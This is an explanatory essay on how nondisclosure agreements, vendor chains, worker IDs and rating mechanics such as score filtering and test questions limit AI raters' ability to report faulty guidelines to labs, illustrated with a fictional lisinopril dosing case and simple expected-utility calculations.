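# Nondisclosure agreements, worker anonymity and what AI raters can report to labs

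## What raters do and how a problem could be reported

AI raters are paid to judge, compare, label or rewrite the outputs of AI systems. The labs that build those systems, such as Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA, use the judgments to train their models and measure how well they work. Many raters have no contract with the lab. They work for a vendor (an outsourcing firm or online platform such as Appen, Telus, GlobalLogic or Scale AI) and score outputs by the lab's written guidelines, which can be very long. Google's guidelines for search raters ran to 182 pages in September 2025. Raters are often the first people in a position to notice that an output is harmful or that a guideline is wrong. What they notice helps only if there is a feedback channel, a way for their reports to reach someone at the lab with the power to act on them.

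Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has weak kidneys and asks for a starting dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Response 1 gives a low dose, explains that kidney function changes the dose and refers him to a pharmacist. Response 2 gives a higher dose without qualification. Under the guideline, raters must prefer the more direct and confident answer, which favors Response 2. The rater comparing them believes the dose in Response 2 is wrong for this man.

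The case is fictional, but it closely resembles real rating work. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reported that Google's instructions for rating Bard, its chatbot at the time, included an example about the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril. Google asked raters to watch for inaccurate content, relying on what they already knew or a quick web search. They did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness, and some tasks had a deadline of three minutes. Raters do encounter wrong medical answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which presents a 2025 survey and interviews by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes one rater's description of a recent task in which the model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The rater called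 this "completely false."

### From guideline to score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. NVIDIA's researchers wrote the guidelines, and two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Each item was a conversation with two possible responses, and three to five raters judged it independently. They each chose a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid. Raters then justified their choice in 10 to 50 words.

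The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most with one another and discarded the rest. If those three were still more than two points apart, they dropped the item. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the dose case, although at NVIDIA itself a flag for medical advice takes a task out of rating altogether. If five raters see the pair, four might follow the guideline and give 2, 2, 2 and 3, while the worried rater gives −3. The three closest scores are the 2s, so her −3 is dropped and the item enters the training data as a clear win for the confident dose. If only three raters see the pair and give 2, 2 and −3, the spread is five points and the item is discarded. It is also discarded if she marks both responses as invalid, whatever the others think. She can therefore sometimes get one bad item removed, but nobody learns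 in any of these cases that the guideline produced it.

Filtering this way makes sense because some raters are careless and some questions are matters of taste. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among their raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they credit this partly to the filtering. High agreement in a finished dataset is therefore weak evidence that nobody objected.

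The chain of contracts can be longer than NVIDIA's. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater at one of those firms is three contracts away from the people who wrote her guideline.

Vendors and clients use two tools to make her comply with it. The first is the average estimated time (AET), the number of minutes a task is supposed to take, which vendors use to judge a rater's speed or to set her pay. A Telus rater told the union's researchers that if he spent ten minutes on a task with a five-minute estimate, he got paid for five. The second is the test question, a task with a fixed "correct" answer that the client mixes in with the real ones. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* explains that clients can use test questions as an entrance quiz, as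 a running check, or both. According to Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, clients can also set an accuracy threshold, and the platform automatically removes raters who fall below it. If the lab has made the lisinopril pair a test question and recorded Response 2 as correct, a rater who trusts her own knowledge of the drug gets it wrong, and a few more such errors may get her removed from the job.

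### What the lab does with the scores

In training, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank a model's possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. The lab combines the rankings where several people judged the same output.
3. It uses the result to build a reward model, a second model that can assign a score to any output, including ones no rater ever saw.
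4. It adjusts the original model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Because of steps 3 and 4, a guideline matters much more than a single rating. One rater's mistake on one pair mostly averages out across many ratings. But a guideline that favors confident answers biases every rater who follows it in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. The reward model can then apply the preference for unqualified answers to other drugs and other patients.

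Labs also use scores for evaluation, when they compare versions of a product. To test a change to its search engine, Google says it draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two sets of results for each, one from the current version and one from the changed version. In its *General Guidelines* (2024), Google assures raters that no single rating can directly move a page up or down. The ratings measure how well the search engine is working and supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Google made a similar point to Alba about its AI products, adding that it had many other ways of promoting accuracy. Even if all of that is true, the dose problem remains, because a faulty guideline affects the whole batch of ratings, and engineers look at the batch when they choose between two versions.

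According to Coyne, whether a lab would want to hear a rater's objection depends on what the lab takes her role to be. If she is extending the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, she should answer as they would, and they have no reason not to overrule her when they think she is wrong. If she is supplying independent evidence, it would be irrational for them to ignore her. Or she may have some authority of her own, as part of a representative sample of the public. Test questions fit the first role, because they check raters against the designers' own "gold" labels. However, the right dose of lisinopril does not depend on what a lab prefers. On a question of fact, a rater's dissent is evidence if she knows something about the subject, but a test question cannot distinguish a rater who correctly disagrees with the answer key from one who is not paying attention.

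She could also be mistaken about the guideline. Google told Alba that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tasks meant to train tone or presentation. Perhaps the lisinopril pair is one of those tasks, and someone else is checking the doses. She cannot know this herself, but someone could tell her if there were a working channel.

### Four routes for a problem

Every rater can report a problem through the score itself. The score goes through the vendor's or lab's platform into a dataset, though the filter can remove it. A −3 records that one person strongly preferred Response 1. If the lab asks for a written justification, the rater can add more useful information, such as "the dose in Response 2 is too high for a patient with weak kidneys." But NVIDIA averaged the numbers, and a written explanation changes nothing unless someone reads it and connects it with the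 guideline.

A rater can convey more by flagging a problem within the task. On Google's search platform, she can press a red button labeled "Report a Problem / Release this Task" and choose a reason from a menu. Google (2025) gives examples of two reasons in its guidelines: "lack expertise," for specialized queries, and "technical problem," for pages that display badly. Neither fits the dose case, in which the rater thinks she knows something the guideline leaves out. She can leave a comment, and if no option seems right, Google refers her to her employer. She may also have to explain herself later, depending on how many tasks she releases and of what type. Releasing the task does not resolve the problem, since another rater may pick it up and score it exactly as the guideline requires.

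Another weakness of comment boxes is that raters get no reply. The Google raters Alba interviewed said the comment box on each task was their only way to communicate directly with Google, and that they did not know where their feedback went.

Appen has a better system for one special case, disputed test questions. Its raters can contest the official answer to a test question, and the client sees what percentage of judgments on each question raters contested and what percentage they missed. Appen's *Guide to: Test Question Review Page* recommends reviewing the questions with high figures, partly to make sure that the questions are correct. If a third of raters contest the lisinopril answer, the client has reason to doubt the answer key, and no individual rater has had to press the complaint. However, the client still has to look at the figures, and each figure covers only one question, not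 the rule behind it.

The best way to report the problem is to send a message about the guideline. The rater can tell her team lead, the vendor or, where she can, the lab that the rule makes raters reward overconfident doses, give three examples and ask for an exception for medical questions. No score or menu option can hold that much detail. The difficulty is that the message may have to pass through several people. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes both a short path and a long one. Over about a year, IBM's researchers had two groups write and correct test conversations for chatbots. Seven raters worked inside IBM and could reach the researchers by email, Slack or video call and get an immediate, personal reply. The other forty worked for an annotation company and sent their questions through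 its representative, who met the researchers weekly, received the answers in a batch and decided how to pass them on. The researchers never received the outside group's feedback on the tutorial materials.

Having a vendor between a lab and its raters doesn't necessarily prevent problems from being reported. *SAM 3* (2025) describes how Meta's researchers, developing a model that picks out objects in images and video, met their vendor every week, answered its questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet, kept a chat thread open and frequently updated the guidelines with the new cases. This lets the vendor raise questions with the lab, but a rater's doubt still has to reach the vendor's staff before it can enter the spreadsheet. Other projects may lack even this channel. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that practitioners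 described information getting lost in hand-offs between the client, the quality-control team and the people doing the labeling, and that one of them cited the lack of any channel for clarifications.

In 2023, Google's raters told Alba that Google had never communicated with them directly about their AI work and that everything came filtered through their employer. Google said it "is simply not the employer" of these workers. In the dose case, this means that the complaint goes to the vendor and doesn't reach the lab that wrote the rule. Sometimes the rater could not write to the lab even if she were willing to try, because she doesn't know which lab it is. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) found that vendors commonly list projects under nicknames without naming the client.

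Disclosure means taking the matter outside the chain of command, to colleagues, a union, the press or a regulator. A rater can hardly tell alone whether she has misread the guideline or whether all the raters are rewarding bad doses, but she can find out by comparing notes with twenty others. Outsiders could receive everything, including the text of the rule, the examples, the time limit and the history of ignored messages. But they can only press the lab to change a guideline, and an editor or official who isn't interested can drop the story. The rater can also lose her job. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater on Google's products, warned Congress in a letter that the pace of the work could make Bard "dangerous." The next month Appen dismissed six raters, who alleged in a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board that the letter was the reason. Appen had cited business conditions,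 and the six had their jobs back before the end of June.

### What might stand in the way

Three obstacles to reporting recur. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker to reveal whatever it defines as confidential, may deter the rater from showing the guideline to anyone outside the project. The vendor records her work and passes it on under a worker ID, which is an account number or pseudonym, so the lab may receive a remark but have no one to ask about it. She may also fear being dismissed, suspended, not renewed or transferred off the project, and so give the confident answer its 3 and move on to the next task.

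It is unclear whether nondisclosure agreements and worker anonymity stop raters' remarks from reaching labs, or whether the remarks mostly get lost for more ordinary reasons, such as a vendor manager having many questions and only one meeting a week. Even if remarks do get lost, the model may not be any worse, because a lab may also catch a wrong dose through its own testing, specialist reviewers or user complaints.

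## What theory predicts about when raters stay silent

Economists and management researchers studied why people keep quiet about faults long before there were AI raters. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone who is unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, and so more likely to speak up first. Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members, but later writers adapted his scheme to trade unions. *Take the Mic* (2025), TechEquity's guide to how workers can influence workplace technology, traces the current idea of "worker voice" to those writers.

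### Why quitting changes little

Exit can correct a fault even if no one explains it, because managers look for the cause when customers leave and revenue falls. But Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways went on performing badly even though shippers could switch to trucks. The shippers who cared most about service, and would have complained the loudest, switched first, and managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the state covered the deficit.

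A rater who quits over the lisinopril rule has about as much effect as one of those shippers. The vendor hires a replacement, who may know nothing about kidneys, and the lab receives as many ratings as before. If raters who care about accuracy are more likely to quit, those who remain will follow the rule more uniformly, and the lab's agreement figures will rise.

Her voice is weak for a related reason. In Hirschman's account, a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave and the organization would miss her. Her vendor won't miss her, because it can replace her in a few days. Loyalty doesn't help much either, since she has no dealings with the lab. She may feel a duty to the man with weak kidneys, which could be enough to make her speak. Otherwise she can stay in the job, say nothing and give the confident answer its 3.

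### Danger and futility

Morrison and Milliken discuss why whole workforces go quiet in *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 article on organizational silence. In the workplaces they describe, employees share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. They mostly blame managers, who dislike bad news (particularly from below) and tend to assume that workers are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a healthy sign. They expect more silence in firms that compete on low cost and in firms with many layers, where people at the top rarely meet people at the bottom and have less reason to trust them. A rater three contracts away from the person who wrote her guideline is in a similar position to workers at the bottom of a firm with many layers.

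Part of the theory fits raters badly. Morrison and Milliken think a shared climate of silence develops most easily among people who talk to one another, depend on one another's work and stay for a long time. A rater working alone at home, on a project with high turnover, may never absorb it. But if she notices a fault, she also can't find out whether anyone else has seen it, so she may keep quiet because she isn't sure.

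In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason for staying silent was fear of getting a bad name, for example as a "troublemaker" (30%), followed by fear of damaging relationships (27.5%), a belief that speaking up would be futile (25%) and fear of retaliation (22.5%).

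Consultants and bankers are a poor sample of raters, but the differences help predict why raters stay silent. Someone the lab knows only by a worker ID has much less reason to worry about her reputation and relationships than someone who needs colleagues to get her work done. A sense of futility and fear of retaliation should therefore account for more of the silence among raters. Some of the interviewees could talk to their bosses about a specific task but not about wider problems in the organization, which suggests that a bad guideline might be one of the easier things for raters to raise. However, 35% of interviewees had kept quiet about the way work was organized or how well the organization was doing.

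Research summarized by NYU Stern suggests that supervisors can reduce silence by making employees feel less powerless and showing that they really want input. But a vendor's team lead who welcomes input may still be unable to change a guideline that belongs to the lab.

### The price of a report

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each outcome by how likely she thinks it is. A simple version for a rater is that she reports only if

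p × V > q × L + c

On the left, p is the chance that the report changes anything and V is what the change would be worth to her. On the right, q is the chance that reporting gets her removed, L is the income she would then lose, and c is the value of the unpaid time she spends on the report.

These numbers are illustrative, but the pay and hours are close to what raters told AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours makes $435 a week. If removal would leave her without work for eight weeks, L is $3,480. A 2% chance of removal then has an expected cost of $69.60, and fifteen minutes of unpaid writing brings the total to $73.35. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of changing anything, V has to exceed $1,467 ($73.35 ÷ 0.05).

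The chance that the lab acts on a rater's report, p, can be 5% even if nobody is hostile to raters. If a report has to pass through three people who each forward half of what they receive, 12.5% of reports reach the lab. If the lab acts on 40% of those, p is 5%.

If she loses five unpaid minutes a week worrying over medical items, a better guideline would save her about $65 a year, far less than the $1,467 she would need to gain for reporting to be worthwhile. Even with no risk of punishment (q = 0), she would be spending $3.75 worth of time on a 5% chance of saving $65, which is worth $3.25. To get a report from her, the lab would therefore need to do more than credibly promise not to punish raters. It would also have to pay her for the fifteen minutes or convince her that someone will act on what she writes.

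Most of the benefit of a report goes to the lab and its users. If correcting the guideline were worth $100,000 to them, a 5% chance of correcting it would be worth $5,000, many times what the report costs the rater, but she can't collect any of that. Every other rater on the project faces the same calculation, and each can hope that somebody else will report the problem.

The inequality leaves out conscience, unless V includes it. A former nurse, for example, might put a very high value on preventing a wrong dose. The inequality also leaves out fear. Milliken and colleagues think this is a serious omission, because frightened people remember whatever confirms their fear and overestimate the danger. If the true risk of removal is 2% but the rater believes it is 10%, V has to exceed $7,035.

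### Why more raters don't cure a bad guideline

A lab might not worry about one silent rater if several people judge every item. Take five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

If five raters each independently give the right answer 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for five opinions. But if the guideline prescribes the wrong answer and each rater follows it 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 94.2% of the time. With eleven raters, that rises to 98.8%.

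Instructions can bias the data that workers produce. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks for language understanding and found that the examples in the instructions often followed recognizable patterns. Crowdworkers then wrote many more items that followed those patterns, and models struggled to generalize beyond them. These workers were imitating examples, which is a milder problem than obeying a wrong rule.

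Test questions built on the same guideline then screen out raters who disagree with it, as in the lisinopril case. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes the usual assumption for fully objective tasks, which is that each question has one correct answer and any disagreement with the gold standard is an error. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on hidden test questions. The researchers removed anyone who failed more than a set share of these, such as 20%, and discarded all their judgments. If a quarter of the test questions depend on the bad rule, a rater who refuses to follow it but gets everything else right fails 25% of them, so a 20% limit would remove her and discard her good ratings too.

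Other cutoffs are lower. *MultiProSE* (2025) reports discarding a rater's labels when her trust score fell below 70%, so a score of 75% would pass. But both projects told raters when they had missed a test question. This feedback helps people who misunderstood the task, and it also shows an objector which answer to give next time.

A formal model of rating can be used to estimate how careless an objector looks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that can't observe how committed a rater is. The company estimates her commitment from test questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a statistical test. In one version, a committed rater answers as an ideal rater would and an uncommitted one picks at random. That version doesn't include raters who pay attention but disagree with the key. If the ideal answer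 is certain, a rater who is committed a fraction θ of the time matches it with probability (1 + θ)/2. The objector who matches 75% of the time therefore gets an estimated θ of 0.5, the same as a rater who guesses on half the items.

Liu and colleagues recommend using only test questions with highly certain answers, which should exclude a question about a disputed dose. However, they use a reward model to select the questions. If a lab's reward model were trained on ratings made under the bad guideline, it could be very confident about the wrong dose.

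### Finding the fault without a report

Labs may be able to learn about problems without anyone speaking up, contrary to what the theory assumes. Raters disagree with one another, skip tasks and type comments as part of their normal work. This takes little time and no courage, so the inequality barely applies. A lab with thousands of raters could find a bad guideline in its own data well before anyone risked their job to complain about it.

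Some researchers already work this way. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 items to expose missing and ambiguous rules. The researchers answered questions and revised the guidelines before the main work began. For *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand implied meaning, a trained reviewer examined 47 of 300 scenarios that automatic checks had flagged, mainly for strong disagreement. The researchers treated low agreement as a reason for expert review and excluded no raters.

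In the five-rater example, all five follow the bad rule on only 33% of items, so about two-thirds of the items contain some dissent. The lab would see the same rate under a good guideline if raters made careless mistakes 20% of the time. To tell objections from careless mistakes, the lab has to look at which items and raters the dissent comes from. Careless mistakes should be scattered, while objections to a dosing rule should cluster on medical questions and among raters who know some medicine. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis, by class and by subgroup. A lab that does it before filtering out the minority scores has a real chance of catching the lisinopril rule.

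Managers don't always check why raters disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research in which managers often treated every low-agreement rating as a worker's error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when the likelier cause was an ambiguous or impossible task.

The method works best on a vague guideline. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) explains that raters interpret instructions differently when they are imprecise or fail to address edge cases, and that clearer instructions can fix the problem. "Prefer the more confident answer" leaves little room for interpretation. If raters follow that rule 99% of the time, only 4.9% of items contain any dissent, and ordinary mistakes could easily account for that. Test questions, time limits and the departure of the most scrupulous raters all increase compliance, so the signal weakens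 as pressure to conform grows.

When raters stay silent, high agreement can be misleading. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they are all applying the same flawed assumption. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) treats high agreement as a sign of clear instructions and straightforward data, but clear instructions can still be wrong. A similar doubt applies to the 50-item pilot. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* found that all five raters gave completely different labels on only about 1% of items, and took this as evidence against systematic ambiguity. That is fair evidence against ambiguity, but a clear and wrong rule could produce the same result. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* sensibly classes poor guidelines as a cause of inaccurate labels as well as inconsistent ones.

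Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems into five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. None of these covers a clear instruction that prescribes the wrong answer, and a rater who resists one falls under "error," which they define as not following instructions. Their wider argument does cover the case, because they want teams to check whether ratings measure the right thing. Eight of their ten interviewees checked a sample of ratings by hand, which would expose the bad dose if the checker knew the drug.

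Skips are no better than disagreement at revealing a clear but wrong rule, because a rater who understands the rule and feels bound by it has no reason to skip. Comments work better because she can give a confident answer the score the guideline requires and still type "this dose is too high" in the box, although someone at the lab has to read it.

### What anonymity does to the odds

If nobody can connect a report with the person who wrote it, q should fall. Morrison and Milliken therefore advise organizations to set up formal channels for employees to speak anonymously. TechEquity lists anonymous complaints among the ways an individual worker can be heard, but it puts more faith in unions and other collective bodies. It also says workers need protection from retaliation.

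But p may fall as well. A lab that receives an unsigned note about lisinopril can't ask for examples or find out whether the writer is a pharmacist. It may also take the note less seriously. Morrison and Milliken observe that managers are more suspicious of bad news from people they don't know well.

The inequality shows how these effects trade off. If anonymity cuts the chance of removal from 2% to 0.2%, the expected cost of reporting drops from $73.35 to $10.71. If p also drops from 5% to 1%, V has to exceed $1,071 for her to report, down from $1,467. But if p drops to 0.5%, V has to exceed $2,142, and anonymity has made her less likely to report. Anonymity makes her more likely to report only if p stays above about 0.73%.

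A worker ID can combine the disadvantages of being named and being anonymous. The vendor has to know who the rater is to pay her, so the company that can remove her can also trace her complaint. The lab may still be unable to ask her anything, in which case q doesn't change and p falls. An ID that stays the same across tasks can still be useful, because it lets the lab see that one person keeps objecting to doses and nothing else. The theory supports a pseudonym that lets the lab write back to the rater without letting the vendor see who replied.

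## What the confidentiality contracts say

An NDA can keep a rater from reporting a bad guideline if it forbids the report or if she believes it does. Some workers have never had a copy of the NDA they signed, so they can't check what it forbids.

### The data-access audit

For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained copies of the contracts by using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It lets people ask an organization for the personal data it holds about them, and the organization normally has a month to answer. Five former workers, who were co-researchers on the study, sent requests to their old employers, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. They had worked mainly as content moderators, reviewing user posts rather than AI outputs, but Sama also sells data labeling.

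Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. The workers pointed out that Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands, and both companies then sent at least part of what they held. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form tied to a no-reply address and sent one of them a broken link. It eventually produced a contract for one worker and an appointment letter for another, but neither for the third. Sama sent both of its former workers their contracts and NDAs. It had not given them copies of the NDAs when it hired them.

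Sama called the agreement "mutual." Tighanimine and colleagues discuss three of its 17 clauses:

- **Clause 1** defines confidential information. The definition includes information about employees, personally identifiable information and anything related to the company's operations. It would therefore cover a worker's own hours, tasks and performance targets. In the lisinopril case, it would cover the guideline, the three-minute deadline and the fact that other raters share her doubts.
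- **Clause 6** keeps the duty of secrecy in force for five years after the job ends. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week.
- **Clause 7** lets the company ask a court to order a worker to stop speaking, in addition to seeking money. A worker who defies such an order can face penalties from the court itself.

The copy of the NDA that Sama first sent one worker was missing its second page, which held clauses 4 to 11, including the five-year term and the court orders. Sama supplied the full document after a second request.

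Much of this is ordinary contract language. *Contractor Services Agreement* (2021), a fill-in template under California law that is unrelated to AI, also treats workers' pay as confidential, provides for court orders and sets no end date for secrecy. But its exceptions let contractors report suspected violations of law to officials and discuss their working terms where the law protects such discussions. Tighanimine and colleagues mention no such exceptions in Sama's agreement, but they don't reproduce the full text, so it may contain some.

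A document supplied by the company proves that a clause exists better than an interview could, but a sample of five can't show how common the clause is. Both NDAs came from one vendor, and all five workers were unusual in having already spoken publicly about their conditions. Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and don't claim that it is statistically representative.

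### Terms at other vendors

Some vendors publish their rules, including the *Community Guidelines* (2023) for raters on Scale AI's Outlier platform, Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* and HumanSignal's *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*. Reporters at Intercept Brasil examined Appen's terms of use and dozens of internal documents from several vendors. The Pulitzer Center's *How the artificial intelligence industry profits from an unprotected digital working class* reports their findings.

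| Vendor | What workers may not do | What remains open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Share project information with "any third-party or other taskers"; keep records outside Outlier's systems | "The appropriate channel for raising questions or concerns" |
| Appen, from the Pulitzer Center | Discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats; share guidelines with anyone who hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement | Appen's own communication channels |
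| HumanSignal | Share task content, client names or project details "outside the platform," even after a project ends | Formal appeals against quality decisions and account penalties |
| Mercor | Name clients, post completed tasks or share other workers' questions online | Support staff; public reviews of Mercor; general descriptions of the work |

The penalties can be severe. Appen warns of "permanent removal" and legal action. OneForma, another vendor the reporters examined, has workers accept sole liability for leaks and give up collective legal claims. Mercor is more open about its agreements, which it says workers can read in full before signing and download later, although they can't change any clause.

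### Can a rater report upward?

None of these terms forbids a rater from telling her vendor that a guideline is wrong. A secrecy clause restricts sharing information with people who aren't supposed to have it, and the vendor already has the guideline. Outlier even directs workers to a channel for raising concerns.

Outlier prohibits "false or frivolous reports" through its support channels, and a rater who is only fairly sure that a dose is wrong may wonder whether her report would count as one. Outlier also requires workers to report leaks promptly and gives an email address for doing so, but it doesn't say which channel is the "appropriate" one for a concern about a task.

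Writing directly to the lab is riskier. Outlier forbids workers to discuss projects outside "approved project communication channels," so emailing an engineer at the lab would break that rule unless Outlier had approved it, even though the lab wrote the guideline and would learn no secret. Mercor's *Terms of service* bar workers from working for a client they met through Mercor until two years after the engagement ends. That rule is meant to stop clients and workers from bypassing Mercor, but a cautious rater might take it as a warning not to contact the client at all.

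There may also be several companies between her and the lab. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (March 2026), written for the Dutch research organization SOMO, Silva identified at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These figures come from public sources and probably miss some vendors.

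SOMO's map shows how many vendors a lab uses, but the vendors' own documents are more useful for working out how many companies stand between the lab and one rater. Scale AI distinguishes its own staff from people who do tasks as independent contractors of another company, Smart Ecosystem, Inc., or its subsidiaries. If a lab contracts with Scale, Scale with Smart Ecosystem, and Smart Ecosystem with the rater, three contracts separate the rater from the lab. Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2022) specify that its raters are contractors of Appen and not employees or agents of the customer.

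Confidentiality obligations can pass down such a chain from one contract to the next. Labs impose them on their suppliers, and Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, for example, has a section on confidentiality. The California template requires a contractor to get "substantially equivalent" promises from its own staff before they start. A vendor that has made a broad promise to its client has good reason to demand one at least as broad from its raters.

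Vendors also have commercial reasons to be strict about confidentiality. Silva found that Amazon's cloud business checks whether staff at the labeling vendors it recommends sign NDAs, but found no indication that it checks their working conditions. A single client can account for as much as 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue before it ended their contract in 2024. A vendor could lose that much revenue over a leak, while an overly broad NDA costs it almost nothing. Depending so heavily on one client could also make a vendor reluctant to tell that client its guideline is dangerous, whatever the rater's contract permits.

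### Fear beyond the wording

Workers often behave as if their NDAs forbid more than the published terms do. Miceli and Dinika, in *Data Workers' Inquiry*, describe a worker who reviewed graphic content every day and said her NDA prevented her from explaining the job even to her psychotherapist. She told the therapist, whose profession also requires secrecy, "I work for a call centre," and the counseling did her little good. Miceli and Dinika don't quote the clause. She may have read it correctly, because a definition as broad as Sama's could cover almost anything about a job, or she may have been more careful than she needed to be.

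*How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports how many data labelers and content moderators refused interviews with the labor rights group Equidem. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 approached refused (71%), as did 68 of 110 in Kenya (62%). Local organizers and union leaders blamed NDAs, and a former data labeler in Colombia said people were too scared even to say the word.

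These refusal rates are high, but the explanation is secondhand, since Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee don't report any reasons from the people who refused. Some may have been tired, busy or suspicious of strangers, and there is no comparison group of similar workers without NDAs.

Fear doesn't stop every rater from breaking company terms. Many Appen raters in Brazil joined unofficial support groups, although the company's terms restrict such groups. One rater, Gabriela, said the groups helped her feel less alone. The groups can also help raters fix a technical problem and get paid the same week, so raters have more to gain from them than from an interview with a researcher.

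Workers are probably more afraid when they can't check the text of their NDA. A rater without a copy has to rely on memory or on what her manager tells her. Read Before You Sign, an anonymous guide to AI contractor agreements, warns that some NDAs make their own terms confidential. The guide doesn't name the vendors, so this is weak evidence, but a worker under such a term might hesitate to ask anyone what it means. Giving workers a copy, as Mercor does, would cost a vendor nothing and leave workers with less to guess about.

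All of this evidence concerns speech to outsiders: therapists, families, researchers and other workers. It doesn't show that NDAs frighten raters out of telling a team lead about a wrong dose. Tighanimine and colleagues heard that moderators kept quiet inside the company because their contracts were short. One co-researcher said that raising concerns carried no weight and risked termination. Managers often told workers to train new colleagues, which the workers took as a sign that the company could easily replace them.

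### How a ban on outside speech weakens inside complaints

Even if an NDA permits a report to the vendor, it can make the report less convincing. Suppose twenty raters on Outlier separately suspect that the lisinopril rule rewards dangerous answers. Each can write to support, but none may share the task instructions with the others. The vendor receives a few separate reports, or perhaps just one, instead of a letter signed by all twenty. Raters at different vendors may also be applying the same rule for the same lab, and their contracts prevent them from finding out.

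In the earlier calculation, a report that had to pass through three people had a 5% chance of changing anything. If twenty signatures raised each person's chance of forwarding it from 50% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to about 20%. Reporting would then be worthwhile if a better guideline were worth about $358 to the rater, instead of $1,467. The 80% is a guess, but the comparison illustrates how much a rater can lose when she has to complain alone.

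Evidence is also hard to keep. Outlier bars workers from keeping any records or logs about its materials outside its own systems, so a rater who wants to collect examples of overconfident doses loses them all if the company disables her account. She can't show the two responses to a friend who is a pharmacist either, because Outlier requires workers to complete tasks without help from other people unless an administrator specifically requires such help.

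Hirschman's point about exit applies here too. If a rater can't take her complaint to a reporter, a union or another rater, the manager can ignore her at little risk.

Secrecy can also make losing the job more expensive. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that NDAs hurt workers' resumes because workers can't describe what they did in detail. If this lengthened the search for new work from eight weeks to twelve, the rater in the calculation would take the risk only if the better guideline were worth at least $2,163 to her.

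A vendor could reasonably reply that the ban sends questions to the people who can answer them. If twenty raters settle a doubt among themselves on WhatsApp, they may all adopt the same wrong reading, and the lab would see only strong agreement. But sending questions to the vendor helps only if someone there answers. HumanSignal's *How we're different from other platforms* lists unanswered support tickets among the industry's common frustrations. HumanSignal has an interest in making its competitors look bad, but the Google raters Alba interviewed also didn't know where their comments went.

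### Which secrets need protecting

Labs have good reasons to demand confidentiality. Raters may see answers from unreleased models, and the tasks can reveal what a lab is trying to improve. HumanSignal says it has its rules because many projects involve "non-public data from AI companies." According to Silva, Google moved to cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company in June 2025, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data.

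A vendor can also lose business after a data breach. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) attributes the exposure of workers' personal information to malware in LiteLLM, a software tool that Mercor used. SC Media reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor as a result. No rater had leaked anything, so an NDA would not have prevented the breach.

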